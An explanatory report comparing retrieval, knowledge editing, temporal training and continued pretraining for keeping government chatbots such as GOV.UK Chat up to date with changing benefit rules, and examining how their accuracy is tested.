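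An organization that runs an open model can edit it, as the Lisbon researchers could with Gervásio 70B. They would first have to show that an editing method works on that model. The largest model edited internally in the studies above has 20 billion weights, and AlphaEdit's failures with Phi-3 and Gemma 2 show that a method may not work on an unfamiliar design.

The safest procedure would be to keep an untouched copy of the original weights and a list of all current edits, with the official page and period for each. Whenever a rule changed, the developers could update the list and apply every edit to the original weights in one batch, so that damage from successive edits did not build up. They would then have to test the model's freely written answers, including answers to questions about related benefits and earlier years. The edited weights would not contain a link to the official page,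 so the software would still need retrieval to show users a source. Moving to a newer model would mean calculating and testing every edit again.

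## Training models to know what time their facts belong to

Knowledge editing changes chosen facts, while temporal-awareness training addresses a more general weakness. A language model has no built-in record of when its facts applied or what day it is, so this training teaches it to link facts with time periods.

### Why a model's facts can be older than its stated cutoff

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so a chatbot answering in December 2026 can get the current date only from its input. The age of a fact is also hard to recover, because most sentences don't include a date. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained models on news articles in which only about 4% of sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018.

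The stated cutoff gives the date of the newest training text, but much of the rest may be far older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore defined an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They measured it on Wikipedia as follows:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
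2. They ran a model over the first 512 tokens of every version and calculated its perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar the text is to the model.
3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. The month with the lowest average was the effective cutoff.

The formula for perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives token i. If every token gets a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If every token gets 1/5, the perplexity is 5, and the text is less familiar.

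The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of Wikipedia pages and matched each copy to the most similar monthly version. More than 80% of the copies dated from before 2023. New crawls of the web contain many old copies, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

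Repetition in the training data can also help a developer by making a model's effective cutoff later. The Pythia models were trained on a dataset that included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and their effective cutoff was March 2020. Versions trained without the duplicates had an earlier cutoff.

The gap persists in newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data runs to December 2023, and got May 2019. They also tested how models continue phrases such as "In 2022 there". A model's implied current year is the first year for which "is" and "will" become more likely than "was". For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 2022. Across 13 models, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

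van Adrichem and colleagues count the larger gap as an error, but the two methods partly measure different things. A model can have read text from late 2023 while most of its copies of Wikipedia date from 2019.

The same could happen with the Winter Fuel Payment, because the universal rule lasted much longer than the benefits-only rule. A model with a March 2025 cutoff might answer as if it were still 2023. A public body that runs an open model could test this on old versions of GOV.UK's benefit pages. It would need more than 50 versions, because Cheng and colleagues' estimates became erratic at 50. It would also have to ask the model questions, because low perplexity shows which wording is familiar to the model but not which rule it would state.

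### Marking training text with its date

Dhingra and colleagues put a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each piece of training text, so the model learns to predict a missing word from both the surrounding text and the year. They compared this model with one trained on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018 without labels, and with nine models each trained on a single year.

The test consisted of fill-in-the-blank statements whose answers change, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. Each model had about 740 million weights, apart from the set of nine, which had 6.6 billion in total. The scores measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the right one:

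| Training | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year labels | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small, but some of the corrected answers show the intended effect. When asked what position Theresa May held in 2014, the unlabelled model answered Prime Minister, which she became later, while the labelled model correctly answered Home Secretary. No model predicted a fact that changed after 2018. The labelled model did better on 2019–20 only because it kept more of the facts that had stayed the same.

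Year labels would help someone appealing against a Winter Fuel Payment decision from winter 2024–25. The label "year: 2024" could prompt the model to recall the benefits-only rule without overwriting the others, which knowledge editing has trouble doing. But "year: 2025" would cover two rules, because the government dropped the benefits-only rule that June. A text's publication date can also differ from the period it describes. The press release of 9 June 2025 announced the £35,000 rule but also described the two earlier ones, and all three would get the same label. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and a public body could reduce it by labelling text with the winter each rule applies to.

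Later researchers have built time into the structure of the model. *TiMoE* (2025) combines parts trained on different periods and switches off those trained on text from after the question's date. It was about 3% more accurate on time-sensitive questions than ordinary models of similar size. Other researchers train a separate model for each cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists 26 versions of ChronoGPT, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, with training text ending on 31 December of that year. Each has only about 1.5 billion weights, so they are more useful for research than for running a chatbot.

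### Training a model to give its latest fact

A developer can also improve a model's use of dates after pretraining. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. This is more direct evidence of an early effective cutoff than perplexity, because the model had to state the facts.

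They then tried three ways to move its answers to 2022:

- **Prompting:** they added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question and showed the model five examples with answers from that year.
- **Fine-tuning to a year:** they trained the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. They chose questions for which the right answer had some overlap with ten sample answers from the model, so that training would bring out old knowledge and not add new facts.
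- **Adaptive fine-tuning:** for each question, they worked backwards from 2022 to find the latest year whose answer the model could produce. They trained it to name that year before giving the answer.

| Method | Match with the 2022 answer | Match with the best answer from any year |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

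The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model could not have just memorised the new answers. Training on answers from random years did not have the same effect, so the model had evidently learned to favour recent facts in general. But prompting worked almost as well, and anyone who rents a closed model can do that. Even with the best method, the score for answers correct in 2022 was about half the score for answers correct in any year, so many answers were still out of date.

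For the pensioner with an income of £20,000, this training could make the answer worse. Suppose the model with the March 2025 cutoff has learned both the universal rule and the benefits-only rule. Without the training, it might apply the older, more common rule and correctly answer that the pensioner qualifies. With the training, it would apply the newer rule and answer "no", which has been wrong since June 2025. Fine-tuning on old facts could not teach the model that the government would reverse its decision.

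The adaptive method would at least tell the reader which year the answer comes from: "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year 2024, the answer is: only people on Pension Credit or certain other benefits." A pensioner who reads this in December 2026 has a reason to check. But the year may be wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on questions about current facts and found that their scores on Wikipedia data fell by 21.7% on average when the dates in the answers also had to be right.

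### What today's date in the prompt changes

The easiest way to tell a model the date is to put it in the model's instructions. Many services already do this without the user seeing it. According to *Dating the Model* (2026), companies that provide access to models often add the date on their own servers. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined the templates that six open models use to format their input, and five of them took the date from the clock of the computer they ran on. With two of the models, Granite and Mistral, a developer's new instructions replace the default ones, which removes the date. A public body should therefore check which date its chatbot receives, if any.

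For the model with the March 2025 cutoff, each addition to the prompt helps in a different way:

| Added to the prompt | What the model can work out |
|---|---|
| Today's date, 5 December 2026 | The current winter is 2026–27, and someone born in January 1960 is 66 |
| Today's date and the training cutoff | Its rule for the Winter Fuel Payment is at least 20 months old and may have changed |
| The current GOV.UK guide | A single pensioner of 70 gets £200, and HMRC takes it back if their income is above £35,000 |

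Only the guide supplies the new rule, and models don't always draw the conclusions that the date makes possible. van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the instructions of OLMo2-1B, a small model they had trained to use such instructions. When asked for the current year, it answered correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time. The newer and much larger Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year correctly, but its verbs matched only 53.3% of the time. A date in the prompt can change what a model states about the present without changing how it handles the rest of its knowledge.

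*ViAdminShift* (2026) found a similar problem with official information. Vietnam merged many provinces and local units in 2025, and the benchmark tests whether models give the new names. On one set of questions with ordinary instructions, every model shown gave only the old answer at least 78% of the time. Adding today's date made little difference for most models when they answered without extended reasoning. Ten of the 12 still gave only the old answer 68% to 100% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 19% of the time.

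Giving models a tool to look up the date did not solve the problem either. Five of the six models never used it when they weren't told to. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions but still answered with the old province each time.

A wrongly set clock could make a chatbot withhold a current rule that it has learned. On a set of 80 local units, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the old answer alone 6% of the time with ordinary instructions, but at least 80% of the time when told that it was 1 January 2025, before the reform. That was a sensible response to the date it received.

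### Continuing training on newer text

To add a rule made after the cutoff, a developer has to train the model on text that contains it. Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training with newer documents, which takes less compute than starting again. The main risk, as with repeated editing, is that the model will lose older facts.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated a decade of such updates. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on 114 monthly crawls of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024, and released each month to the model in turn. To limit forgetting, they mixed old text with new, a technique called replay. If the budget for month t is B tokens, the newest month gets αB, and each earlier month gets:

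(1 − α)B / (t − 1)

With α = 1/2, half of the text in month 101 is new, and each of the 100 earlier months supplies 0.5%. Without replay, the model's perplexity on older text was about 8.5% higher than if it had been trained from scratch on all the months together. Replay at α = 1/2, combined with training steps that became smaller over the years, removed this gap but made the model slightly worse on the newest text. This combination nearly matched retraining from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

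Replay improved results on mathematics, where old text remains useful, but worsened them on fast-changing subjects such as the programming tool PyTorch. To answer questions about the Winter Fuel Payment, a model needs both old and new text. Replaying the crawls from 2023 would preserve the universal rule for people who ask about that winter, but it would also give the model more examples of a rule that no longer applies. Year labels could keep the old and new rules apart, and Li and colleagues suggest adding them in future work.

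The most recent evidence is fairly encouraging. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on web text from after their cutoffs, then tested them on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the cutoff and 0.027 for earlier events. Each model's average on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

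These averages conceal a good deal of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, the best-performing model, OLMo2-7B, corrected 26.0% of its answers but got 9.3% wrong that it had previously got right. Across 191 comparisons, the relationship was roughly:

share newly wrong = 0.60 × share newly right + 2.5 percentage points

If an update corrects 20 answers out of 100, it should therefore make about 14.5 others wrong, for a net gain of 5.5. Some of these changes are probably lucky or unlucky guesses, which are common on true-or-false questions. Even so, after an update that taught the model the £35,000 rule, a public body would have to retest all its answers about other benefits, because some might have become wrong.

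Öncel and colleagues attribute the better scores on earlier events to the large number of old pages in new crawls. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in their crawls were new. This could help or hurt what a model learns about the Winter Fuel Payment, because a crawler that returns to the GOV.UK guide collects the new rule from the same address, but one that returns to a 2023 newspaper article collects the old rule again. The researchers also kept only text that software rated as highly educational, which might exclude a short official page on how to claim a benefit.

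The computing needs are manageable for a small model. The researchers used one machine with eight high-end graphics processors, and 6 billion carefully selected tokens worked about as well as 40 billion of lower average quality. Most of the benefit came in the first third of training. They recommend repeating post-training after each update, which adds to the work. A public body with its own model could perhaps update it a few times a year, far less often than a search index can be updated.

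### Recognising facts that may have changed

If a model can't learn every new rule in time, it would help if it could recognise which of its answers need checking. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) sorts questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers are likely to change. The earlier *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorted questions into changeable and "evergreen" ones, and usually treated facts that had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years as established. That test is a poor guide to public rules, because a benefit rule that had lasted 25 years would count as established even if the government were about to abolish it.

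Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used dated records to find out which facts had changed since each model's cutoff, such as who led a government or coached a team. They then trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal signals while it answered to predict whether a fact had changed, and tested the classifier on facts it had not seen.

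Across six models with up to 9 billion weights, the classifier gave a changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time. Methods based on the model's confidence did little better than chance, at 49% to 56%. A chatbot that searches only when its confidence is low would therefore miss many outdated answers.

The model cannot have learned about events after its cutoff, so the classifier presumably picks up signs that a fact was likely to change. The simplest such sign is how often it changed before. Elbadry and colleagues compared their classifier with a formula based on that alone:

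risk = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

Here ρ is the average number of changes a year. Suppose the eligibility rule for the Winter Fuel Payment had changed once in the ten years before March 2025, and the date-of-birth limit had changed every year. In December 2026, 1.67 years later, the formula gives a risk of 15% for the rule and 81% for the date. Both had changed by then, but the formula would flag only the date for checking.

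If the software could check only 20% of answers, the classifier would catch 63% of the outdated ones and the formula 49%. The classifier worked less well on facts that rarely appeared with a date in the training text, which probably include the details of minor benefits. The researchers have not yet tested it on legislation.

Searching before every answer about official guidance is still safer because, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns, models may not notice that a question depends on the date if it doesn't mention one. "Do I need Pension Credit to get the Winter Fuel Payment?" is such a question. A classifier of this kind would be more useful in agentic search, where it could force a search the model would otherwise skip. It needs access to the model's internal signals, so it works only with models that the deployer or its supplier runs.

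### Choosing between dated pages

Better handling of time could also help a model choose between search results. Suppose the search returns both the 2024 press release and the current guide, and the user asks, "Should I have got the payment in January 2025?" The older press release is the better source for that question, while the guide is better for a question about this winter. A model trained to link rules with the periods they cover should be more likely to choose the right source, though the studies of date labels and fine-tuning tested only answers from memory.

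When a newer model can't tell what time its facts belong to, an old page can undo the benefit of its newer knowledge. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages led models to give old answers even when the models had learned the new ones.

A deployer can do much of this without training if the index records when each rule applies, by adding today's date to the prompt and instructing the model to use the rules for the period the question is about. For documents with no date, *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) offers a way to estimate one. Its method trains separate search models for different periods and combines their outputs to predict when a text was written. That could help with old PDFs, but an estimated date can't replace a record of when a benefit rule took effect.

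The search model has its own training cutoff. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of a question about which countries the 2020 hurricane season affected. A relevant passage might mention only "Iota", one of the hurricanes, and a search model trained before 2020 would not have learned to connect the two. Official schemes with descriptive names, such as the Household Energy Payment announced in October 2026, should cause less trouble, but a nickname that people start using after the cutoff could cause more. A deployer should therefore include new terms when testing whether the search finds the right page.

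## Retrieval, editing and temporal training compared on the same task

A fair comparison of retrieval, editing and temporal training requires giving each method the same new facts and testing it with the same questions. Researchers have mostly done this with small open models, because outsiders cannot edit the weights of a closed one.

### Further training against retrieval

An early comparison came from Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the cutoffs of the three models they tested. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from the articles. The researchers then either trained each model further on the articles or let it search them. These are the shares of correct answers:

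| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Training on ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval and training on paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval performed much better than editing or temporal training, and adding training to retrieval made every model worse. The test suited retrieval, since each question came from a single passage in the searched collection.

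Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, gave training a better chance. They chose 100 people and places and trained three models on the current versions of 9,171 related Wikipedia pages. They tested the models after every pass through the text, then compared the best pass with retrieval from the same pages. On little-known subjects, Llama 3.1 8B's score for recalling the right answer rose from 44% to 47% with training and to 55% with retrieval. On well-known subjects, both methods reached 63%.

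Training did better than retrieval in one result. OLMo 7B scored at least 60% on 33 of the 100 subjects after training, but on only 25 with retrieval. A deployer might struggle to repeat this, because the models kept learning facts and then losing them while their perplexity steadily improved, so only repeated factual tests could show when best to stop training.

### Editing against retrieval

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared editing with retrieval on 506,035 questions about changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT ruined the models within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. Retrieval was almost perfect on the original questions and scored 78.6% on rephrased ones, but answering took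 up to twice as long.

The researchers gave that retrieval system an unusual advantage by storing the questions with their answers, whereas a public service usually has to find the answer in a page of guidance. Even so, retrieval barely helped with questions that combined two facts, because the search found both only 10% of the time.

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) also tested whether an update damages answers about the past. They collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, such as who ran a company, and tested every method on Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ended in December 2023. One method was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights.

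| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One recent fact | Several recent facts about one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| WISE | 46.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Chronos (time-aware retrieval) | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% |

Ordinary retrieval harmed answers about the past as much as ROME did. The searched collection contained nothing from before 2024, so the model presumably relied on recent facts that were irrelevant to the question. GOV.UK Chat could have a similar problem with appeals about an earlier winter, because its software deletes pages that are no longer in force.

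Chronos, the researchers' method, avoids this by asking the model to recall relevant earlier facts and placing them on a timeline with the retrieved ones. Without that step, GPT-4o's score on facts from before 2024 fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. A public service would do better to keep dated copies of old guidance in its index, since a rule recalled by the model comes without an official source.

Chronos also ranks facts by date:

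score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−d/τ)

Here d is the time between a fact's date and the period in the question, or zero if the date falls within that period. The developer chooses α, which sets the weight of similarity, and τ, which controls how quickly the time score falls.

This formula can rank public rules wrongly. Suppose τ is 180 days and someone asks about January 2025. The government announced the benefits-only rule 156 days before that month began, which gives a time score of 0.42. It announced the £35,000 rule 129 days after the month ended, which gives 0.49. The formula therefore favours a rule that did not yet exist. Recording when each rule starts and ends solves this. The benefits-only rule covered all of January 2025, so its d would be zero. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar approach that indexes laws by the dates on which they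 take effect.

### When the search misses the right document

Retrieval did much worse in a medical test by Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*. They took 283 comparisons of cancer treatments published since 2025 and gave them to five models in weekly batches. The models had 4 or 8 billion weights. The researchers then asked which treatment was better, reworded the question, and finally asked for a treatment recommendation without naming either option. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, for some of the methods:

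| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −18.5 |
| MEMOIR (edits stored beside the weights) | +60.1 | +51.2 | −1.7 |
| SEEKR (fine-tuning with replay) | +64.3 | +50.9 | −0.4 |
| Retrieval by keyword search | +11.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| The right abstract supplied directly | +27.6 | +19.0 | +39.8 |

Fine-tuning and MEMOIR beat retrieval on the first two kinds of question, but neither helped the models make recommendations. Only giving them the right document helped, and the keyword search almost never found it because the question did not name the treatments. Even on the original question, the search put the right abstract in its top three results only 40% of the time.

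People who use public services often ask the same kind of open question. A pensioner who asks "What help can I get this winter?" may never have heard of the Winter Fuel Payment, so the search has to connect the question to the payment. *MedKIT* is a hard test of this because its collection was full of trials of similar treatments, but it shows that choosing retrieval is not enough if the search is poor.

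### Learning a new law and applying it

The experiment closest to a change in benefit rules is *LeKUBE* (2024). Annotators from Chinese law schools altered 180 articles of the Criminal Law and the Civil Code. For each article, they wrote a multiple-choice question about a case whose outcome depended on the change. These are the results for Baichuan2 13B, one of four models:

| Method | Correct answers about the cases |
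|---|---|
| No update | 42.2% |
| ROME | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.4% |
| Retrieval by keyword search | 45.0% |
| The new article supplied directly | 64.4% |

After fine-tuning, the model could reproduce 76.7% of the new articles word for word, but it was hardly any better at deciding the cases. ROME scored zero because the edited model no longer followed instructions. Retrieval was also disappointing, even though the collection labelled every article as the "previous" or "latest" version. The model scored 20 points lower when it had to search for the article than when the article was supplied, so a public body has more to gain from better search than from fine-tuning or ROME.

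### The UK government's reason for choosing retrieval

In a short case study of GOV.UK Chat, DSIT explains why the government chose retrieval. It argues that retrieval gives more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning because GOV.UK content changes frequently.

The case study gives no figures to support this, such as results for a fine-tuned model or how often GOV.UK pages change. The tests it mentions with hundreds of users, and the 90% accuracy that the Government Digital Service reported from its later pilots, both concern the retrieval system, so they cannot show how a fine-tuned model would have performed.

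The reasoning is still sound. *GAIus* (2025), a paper on a legal assistant, estimates that a model fine-tuned on a large body of law could need new training every few days. The experiments on recent events also support the government's choice, though *MedKIT* shows that the promised accuracy depends on the search. Traceability is another strong argument for retrieval and would hold even if GOV.UK rarely changed.

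### One new threshold, three remedies

The table below compares how each remedy would handle the £35,000 threshold for the Winter Fuel Payment. Training a model only to judge dates would not teach it this figure, so the last column is for a model trained further on new text with date labels.

| | Retrieval | Editing | Further training on dated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make the change? | The editors of the GOV.UK guide | Someone with access to the weights, which GDS does not have for Claude | The model's developer, or a public body with its own open model |
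| When does it take effect? | Almost immediately after publication | After an edit lasting seconds or minutes, plus testing | After hours or more of training, plus post-training and testing |
| What else may it disturb? | Answers about earlier winters, if the old text leaves the index | Answers about similar benefits and earlier winters | Potentially any answer |
| How can someone undo it? | Republish the earlier text | Reload the original weights and reapply the other edits | Return to the weights saved before training, which also removes everything else learned |
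| Can a citizen or auditor trace the answer to a page? | Usually, through the link, though the model may have answered from memory | No, though an auditor could inspect a log of edits | No, though the model may name a year |

The speed of retrieval is also a disadvantage if an editor types £53,000 into the source by mistake, because the chatbot can repeat the error within minutes. Editing or training the model at least leaves time for a test.

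Editing loses much of its speed when many rules change together. In *LeKUBE*, ROME took 3,400 seconds for 180 articles, or about 19 seconds each, on four graphics processors. Full fine-tuning took 1,809 seconds on two. Retrieval needed no training, but answering the questions took 248 or 909 seconds, depending on the search method, compared with 124 seconds without retrieval. These times exclude building the index.

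In the medical test by Thede and colleagues, MEMIT had the side effect of lowering scores on neighbouring cancer facts by an average of 27 points, and SEEKR lowered them by 4. SEEKR's gains were also about 21 points smaller on earlier updates than on the latest ones. Retrieval left scores on the neighbouring facts almost unchanged. Methods such as GRACE and WISE also preserved these scores, but they took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer a set of test questions because they do not work with the fast software that usually runs language models. Most of the other methods took 2 to 10 seconds.

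### Combining the remedies

The most practical combination for a public body is an ordinary language model and a search model trained to handle dates. *TEMPS* (2026) adds a measure of time to existing search models. This moved the first relevant passage closer to the top for every model on every dataset, but the top five results as a group got worse on one dataset. In *Plan of Knowledge* (2025), a search model with 0.7 billion weights, trained on time-related questions, outperformed one with 4 billion. GDS could use this approach while renting Claude, because GDS controls the search.

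The evidence on combining retrieval with further training of the language model is mixed. Combining them lowered scores in the 2023 test by Ovadia and colleagues, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that it raised scores for a small, fixed collection. The researchers generated a large amount of varied text from the collection and trained Llama 3 8B on it. The model's accuracy without documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and combining the trained model with retrieval worked better than retrieval with the original model. The variety of the training text may explain why the two studies differ. Because the collection never changed, the experiment did not test what happens when a new rule contradicts the training.

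Li and colleagues suggest using continued training for facts that change slowly and retrieval for the rest, which would reduce the amount of searching. A public-service chatbot built this way would give some answers without a source.

Editing the model's memory would probably fail as a stopgap while a department corrects a page. As long as the search returns the uncorrected page, the model is likely to follow it over the edited memory, as in the experiments with altered documents. It would be quicker and safer to remove the faulty chunk from the index or add a dated correction, approved by the responsible department, that the software always places before the page.

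Other researchers keep the edited facts outside the weights. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason with edited facts, then retrieves the relevant ones for each question. *Co-LMLM* (2026) gives a model an editable memory for facts during pretraining and combines it with ordinary document retrieval. Either design could make corrections easier to withdraw, but a public body would need a model trained to work this way.

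### Missing evidence

All these experiments took place outside live public services. GOV.UK Chat and the gov.pt assistant use retrieval, so their results cannot show how an edited or date-trained model would handle citizens' questions. The experiments' questions came mostly from templates, language models or paid annotators, and tend to identify the subject more clearly than a citizen's question about "the heating money".

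None of the comparisons includes all three of retrieval, editing and training to judge dates. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their method handles time in the search and doesn't change the model's weights. The edited models had at most 13 billion weights, and larger ones might apply new rules better or withstand more edits.

When a benefit rule changes, a public body could fill part of this gap by running an edited open model alongside its live chatbot. The model would answer the same questions, but only the evaluators would see its replies, so there would be no risk to users.

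## How public bodies check answers before and after release

With retrieval, an editor can fix a chatbot's wrong answer within minutes by correcting a page, but someone has to notice the error first. Users are unlikely to notice it, because they are asking about a rule they don't know. The public body running the chatbot therefore has to test it before release and keep testing it afterwards. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has described its methods for GOV.UK Chat in some detail but has published few of the results.

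### Six criteria and three kinds of check

In its account of the chatbot's development, the Government Digital Service lists six criteria for a good answer. The failures in the last column are invented and concern the Winter Fuel Payment:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (faithfulness) | The answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content | It adds a claim deadline that the retrieved page lacks |
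| Relevance and answer rate | It addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains the Cold Weather Payment instead |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It promises £300 to a single pensioner of 70 |
| Factual completeness | It includes all the necessary details | It leaves out the £35,000 threshold |
| Reliability | Performance and answers stay consistent | It answers "yes" one day and "no" the next |
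| Reputational safety | The risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content stays low | It mocks the government for changing the rule twice |

GDS wanted every change to the system to improve at least one of these without making any of the others worse. It checks them in three ways.

Automated tests run each new version on stored questions with known answers. According to DSIT, some of these questions come with an "ideal answer" and others with the category that the question router should choose. Neither set is public.

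People, including content designers and subject experts from several departments, also read the chatbot's conversations and rate its answers. During an earlier pilot, specialists at HMRC scored the answers for accuracy, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. Separate red teams try to make the chatbot misbehave to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

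The third check is live monitoring, in which software scans real conversations and flags possible problems for staff to review. It can find questions that nobody thought to include in the tests.

### What the 90% figure means

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that its chatbot's accuracy rose from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools rated the answers, and accepted one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS adds that an "inaccurate" answer often addressed only part of the question. LITRG's tests of the chatbot's tax answers showed that such answers can still do harm.

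The chatbot also answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS does not explain how this figure relates to the 90% accuracy figure. If the 90% covers only the answers given, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) received an accurate answer, 9% an inaccurate one and 12% none.

GDS also does not state which sample the 90% comes from. It reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot and 1,084 question-answer pairs from the web pilot. It has not published results by topic, the share of answers that software rated, how often the raters agreed or how many of the errors were serious. It reports that GOV.UK Chat scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but does not name them or give their scores.

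Even the starting figure is unclear. In November 2024, the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that answers in the first user test, a year earlier, had been accurate 80% of the time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That is higher than the "earliest" figure of 76%. GDS may have adopted a stricter rule or used different questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the 14-point rise is real improvement.

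In March 2026, another minister, Baroness Lloyd, cited "independent evaluation" of the chatbot in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She did not name the evaluator or give any results.

### How many answers a test needs

Any review covers only a sample of the possible questions, so its result has a margin of error. For a share of accurate answers p and a sample of n answers, the usual 95% margin is:

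margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the 90% came from 1,338 reviewed answers. The margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,338), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 88.4% and 91.6%. If those answers were spread evenly over 16 topics, the number in CitizenQuery-UK, each topic would have about 84 answers and a margin of 6.4 points. If 90% of the tax answers were correct, the true accuracy for tax would probably lie between about 84% and 96%.

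These margins hold only for a random sample of independent questions. The 641 people in the app pilot all used Apple devices. They asked 2,670 questions, about four each, and one person's questions often concern the same problem. The real uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger, and it is larger still for the pilot's satisfaction figures. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful, but it lists only 45 survey responses for that pilot. If the figure comes from those, the margin is 13 points.

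A very small test can be informative if the result is bad enough. In 2025, Canada's Auditor General put six questions to Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, and it answered two accurately. Other public AI tools answered five of the six accurately, according to a committee record on openparliament.ca. The agency had recorded an accuracy of 70% for Charlie and about 90% for an unreleased new version, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get two or fewer of six typical questions right only about once in 800 tests. At 70%, this would happen about 7% of the time. The audit therefore casts some doubt on the 70% figure but does not refute it, and it provides no evidence about the new version.

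People who phone staff instead of using a chatbot may also get poor answers. In the same audit, auditors telephoned Canada Revenue Agency staff with general questions. Staff accurately answered just over 54% of the questions on business tax or benefits, but only 17% of those on individual tax, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information*.

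Serious errors, such as an invented fee, should be so rare that a review finds none. If the true error rate is r, the probability of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a deployer needs enough answers for this probability to fall below 5% when r is 1%:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n ≥ 299

If n answers contain no errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If there is one error, the deployer needs about 473 answers to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%. In GOV.UK Chat's pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate response, and its safeguards blocked them all. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 0.6% of similar attempts should succeed, though more skilled attackers might do better.

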